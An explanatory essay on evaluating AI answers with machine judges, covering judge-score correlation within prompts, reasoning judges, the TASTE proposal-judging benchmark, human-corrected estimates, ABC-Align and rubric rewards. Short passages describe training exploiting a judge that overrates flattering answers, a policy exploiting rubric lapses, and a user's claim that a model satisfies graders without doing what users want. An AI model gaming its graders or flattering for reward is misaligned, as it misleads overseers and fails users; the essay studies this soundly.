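People usually check a machine judge by correlating its scores with trusted ones over a whole dataset. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that this check can be misleading. The study used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider acceptable.

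Choosing GPT-5's favourite among the four answers achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that always choosing the best answer would have made over choosing at random. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The explanation is that some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that recognises this will give high scores to the first group and low scores to the second, which raises the overall correlation but doesn't help to choose between answers to the same prompt. Split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The overall correlation is then

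$$r = r_B\sqrt{B_m B_q} + r_W\sqrt{W_m W_q}$$

where $r_B$ is the correlation between the prompt averages and $r_W$ the correlation between the deviations. $B_m$ and $W_m$ are the shares of the judge's variance that lie between and within prompts, and $B_q$ and $W_q$ are the same shares for the reference scores.

Landesberg found that 74% of the judge's variance and 81% of the reference variance lay between prompts, and that the within-prompt correlation, $r_W$, was 0.27. Agreement within prompts therefore contributes $0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}$, or 0.06, to the overall correlation, and agreement about prompts contributes the other 0.41. The overall correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge's deviations within prompts had been pure noise, and only 0.63 if they had matched the reference perfectly.

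Ties made the choices worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt got equal scores 67% of the time, compared with 16% for the reference. Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs of answers directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scored one answer higher, the direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate, so GPT-5 could often identify the better answer even when it had given both the same score.

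The 61% is somewhat inflated, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer and the gains did not always carry over to choosing among four answers on a limited budget. Landesberg also accepted the reference scores from an earlier evaluation project, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well GPT-5 agrees with people. The basic pattern still recurred with judges from several other companies. Landesberg did not test training, but the pattern matters there too, because RLHF and DPO depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

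### Judges that reason for longer

People miss fewer errors when they have more time to check an answer, and the same may be true of models. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested this on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which the judge must find the first wrong step, if there is one. The judges were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They read a solution in one pass or checked each step separately, and some tests used a majority vote over repeated attempts. The table gives their F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

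| Judge | One pass | One pass, majority of eight | Step by step | Step by step, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32 billion | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

The best specialised model, which had 72 billion parameters and scored steps without writing out its reasoning, reached 78.3. Voting works here for the same reason that averaging people's ratings does, because some of a judge's mistakes are random slips in its reasoning. Checking each step separately helped more than repeated passes and used about as much computation as eight of them, since the solutions had 7.6 steps on average.

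Better judges also selected better answers. For the same total computation, choosing from 8 answers with a reasoning judge did 4.3% to 6.6% better than choosing from 64 with a judge that gave scores directly. This can happen because, if scores are normally distributed, the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above average, is $\kappa_n$ times the correlation between score and quality for answers to the same prompt. A judge with a correlation of 0.27 gains 0.63 standard deviations by choosing from 64 answers, while one with a correlation of 0.6 gains 0.85 by choosing from 8.

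Most of these tasks were mathematics, with some programming and science questions, and all had answers that are right or wrong regardless of who judges them. Longer reasoning can help a machine rater find an error in one step of a solution, but it may not help the rater judge which of two plans is more promising.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on a question of that kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

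Baig and colleagues estimated how well an expert would do by comparing these labels with the scores of researchers from the other discussion pair, which agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the worst on about 41%.

Even that 60% may overstate the best model's ability, because the optimiser's curse also applies to picking the best judge. Each model's score has a standard error of about five points. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues found. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. With more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved with more reasoning in both formats.

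Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but their judgements here scored near chance.

Fable 5 also had trouble comparing answers to the same prompt, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's study. It matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Baig and colleagues found that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

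The human labels are also noisy. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, which supports the objection. But noisy labels can't explain the models' results. If the labels are at least as accurate as the other researchers' scores, and the errors are independent, 77% agreement means that at most 13% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect judge would score at least 87%.

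### Correcting many machine ratings with a few human ones

A biased judge can still be useful if a developer measures the bias. Suppose the goal is to estimate the average human rating of a system's answers. The judge scores $N$ answers, and people rate a separate random sample of $n$ answers that the judge scores too. Write $m$ for a machine score and $h$ for a human one. The prediction-powered estimate is the machine average plus the average gap between human and machine:

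$$\hat\mu = \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_j \;+\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(h_i - m_i)$$

The first term has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[m]$ and the second of $\mathbb{E}[h]-\mathbb{E}[m]$. The machine's average cancels, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[h]$ however biased the judge is. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{V_m}{N} + \frac{V_{h-m}}{n}$$

With many machine scores the first part almost vanishes. The second is small if the judge's errors are steady, even if they are large.

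For example, suppose a machine judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 7.4. On 200 other answers, people give an average of 6.6 and the judge gives 7.3, so the corrected estimate is 7.4 − 0.7 = 6.7. If human and machine scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.072. The 200 human ratings alone would give a standard error of 0.106, and it would take about 430 human ratings to match the corrected estimate's precision.

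With a poor judge this correction can do harm. If human and machine scores vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5, the gap varies more than the human ratings do. The remedy is to give the machine scores a weight λ:

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar m_N - \bar m_n)$$

Here $\bar m_N$ is the judge's average on its own $N$ answers, and $\bar h_n$ and $\bar m_n$ are the human and machine averages on the shared sample. The term in brackets averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ. With plenty of machine scores and the best λ, the variance is $(1-r^2)$ times that of the human ratings alone, where $r$ is the correlation between human and machine scores. The same precision therefore takes 81% fewer human ratings when the correlation is 0.9, and 22% fewer when it is 0.47. For a developer who compares two systems on the same prompts, the relevant correlation is the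 one within prompts, and at 0.27 the reduction is only 7%.

The correction makes the estimate match what people would have said on average, so it keeps any bias that people share. It also doesn't change how individual answers rank. If a judge overrates every answer by 0.7, subtracting 0.7 fixes the average, but the same answer still scores highest.

### ABC-Align

Training on corrected ratings works in much the same way, but the correction applies to the gradient instead of the average rating. Let $g_h$ be the gradient from $n$ human-labelled examples, $g_m$ the gradient from machine labels on the same examples, and $G_m$ the gradient from machine labels on a much larger set. The unbiased correction is $g_h + \lambda(G_m - g_m)$. The human labels keep their full weight however good the machine is, so the variance of the corrected gradient usually cannot fall below a floor proportional to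 $1/n$.

Frankel and colleagues accept a little bias in exchange for less variance. Their method, ABC-Align, uses

$$\hat g = a\,g_h + b\,G_m + (1-a-b)\,g_m$$

Setting $a = 1$ gives the unbiased correction, and setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ means trusting the machine completely. If $B$ is the size of the bias in the machine's gradient, the bias that remains is $(1-a)B$. Let $S$ be the part of the variance in the human-label gradient that machine labels cannot predict. With unlimited machine labels, the best $a$ and the resulting mean squared error are

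$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}, \qquad \text{error} = a^*\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The best unbiased method has an error of $S/n$. If the machine's squared bias equals $S/n$, $a^*$ is one half and the error halves. If the squared bias is a tenth of $S/n$, the error falls by 91%, and if it is ten times $S/n$, the error falls by only 9%. Nobody knows $B$ or $S$ in advance, so ABC-Align estimates them from each batch and adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

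In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained models on a grid of fixed values of $a$ and $b$, using either an unbiased or a biased machine labeller. None of the unbiased methods reached the best accuracy in either case, while ABC-Align ended close to the best settings in both. They report that it also beat earlier methods in reward-model training, DPO and GRPO when human labels were scarce. In the largest runs, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using DPO on UltraFeedback and GRPO on school mathematics problems.

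These tests say little about noisy human ratings. The ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI system, and school mathematics has an answer key, so neither test shows how the method copes when people disagree. The formula for $a^*$ also minimises the error of a single step. Over many steps with fresh labels, random errors would cancel while a constant bias would not, so the best setting for one step may accept too much bias for a long run. (If training reuses the same few human labels, their errors won't cancel either, and the exchange looks better.)

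Another difficulty is that training changes the answers. Suppose a judge overrates flattering answers by one point, and 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering. The judge then overrates that model's answers by 0.1 points on average. If training against the judge raises the share of flattering answers to 60%, the average error rises to 0.6 points, and a correction measured on the starting model's answers removes only a sixth of it. ABC-Align re-estimates its weights during training, but it still needs human labels for answers like those the current policy writes.

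### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. An expert lists what a good answer should contain, a model checks each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. Several benchmarks of professional tasks use expert rubrics for grading, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) uses them to train models. The expert writes the rubric once, and a machine can then apply it any number of times. But anything that the expert forgets is missing from every score, and an optimiser has no reason to preserve it.

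*TASTE* offers some evidence on how well judges follow a rubric. When Baig and colleagues gave five models the rubric that the researchers had used, all five matched the human labels more often, by 1 to 15 points, although the smaller gains may be due to chance. The rubric also told raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Even so, the models' written explanations suggest that this decided 42% of their choices between proposals for the same prompt. These results concern judging, and training a policy against the same rubric would give it an incentive to exploit such lapses.

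In recordings of the researchers' discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which a careful machine might avoid. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A rubric would end those disputes by fixing the weights, but its author would then be deciding what matters. In another 23%, the researchers disagreed about what the results would be, for instance how well a technique would generalise, and only an experiment could show who was right.

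### Where automatic checks replace ratings

A rating may be unnecessary when someone can run the experiment. Automatic checks already replace ratings in much of mathematics and programming, and a model can learn from these checks even if they are sometimes wrong.

Models do much better at research when a program scores the outcome. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems that required them to design a series of experiments and learn from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's score with 2.3 times less computation (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so the contrast with *TASTE* doesn't isolate the effect of having an objective score. But a model designing experiments can use its results to correct its course, which it can't do when judging a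 proposal.

frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that researchers can delegate tasks with a checkable numerical result even to an AI they don't trust, but that people must still choose which numbers are worth improving. Some questions, such as whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models, are hard to turn into a number. A model can also become good at satisfying graders without doing what the user wants. Mowshowitz (2026) accuses GPT-6.2 Astra of this in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, though this is a user's impression, not the result of a controlled test.

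For some objectives, human judgement is the only standard. The best setting for a hearing aid is the one its wearer likes best, and a machine can only predict that. The Gaussian process in Balling and colleagues' hearing-aid app is already a machine rater of this kind, and it still needs the user's answers first. By contrast, a machine may one day judge proofs, programs or even research plans better than people do, because those judgements are estimates of something that later events can confirm.
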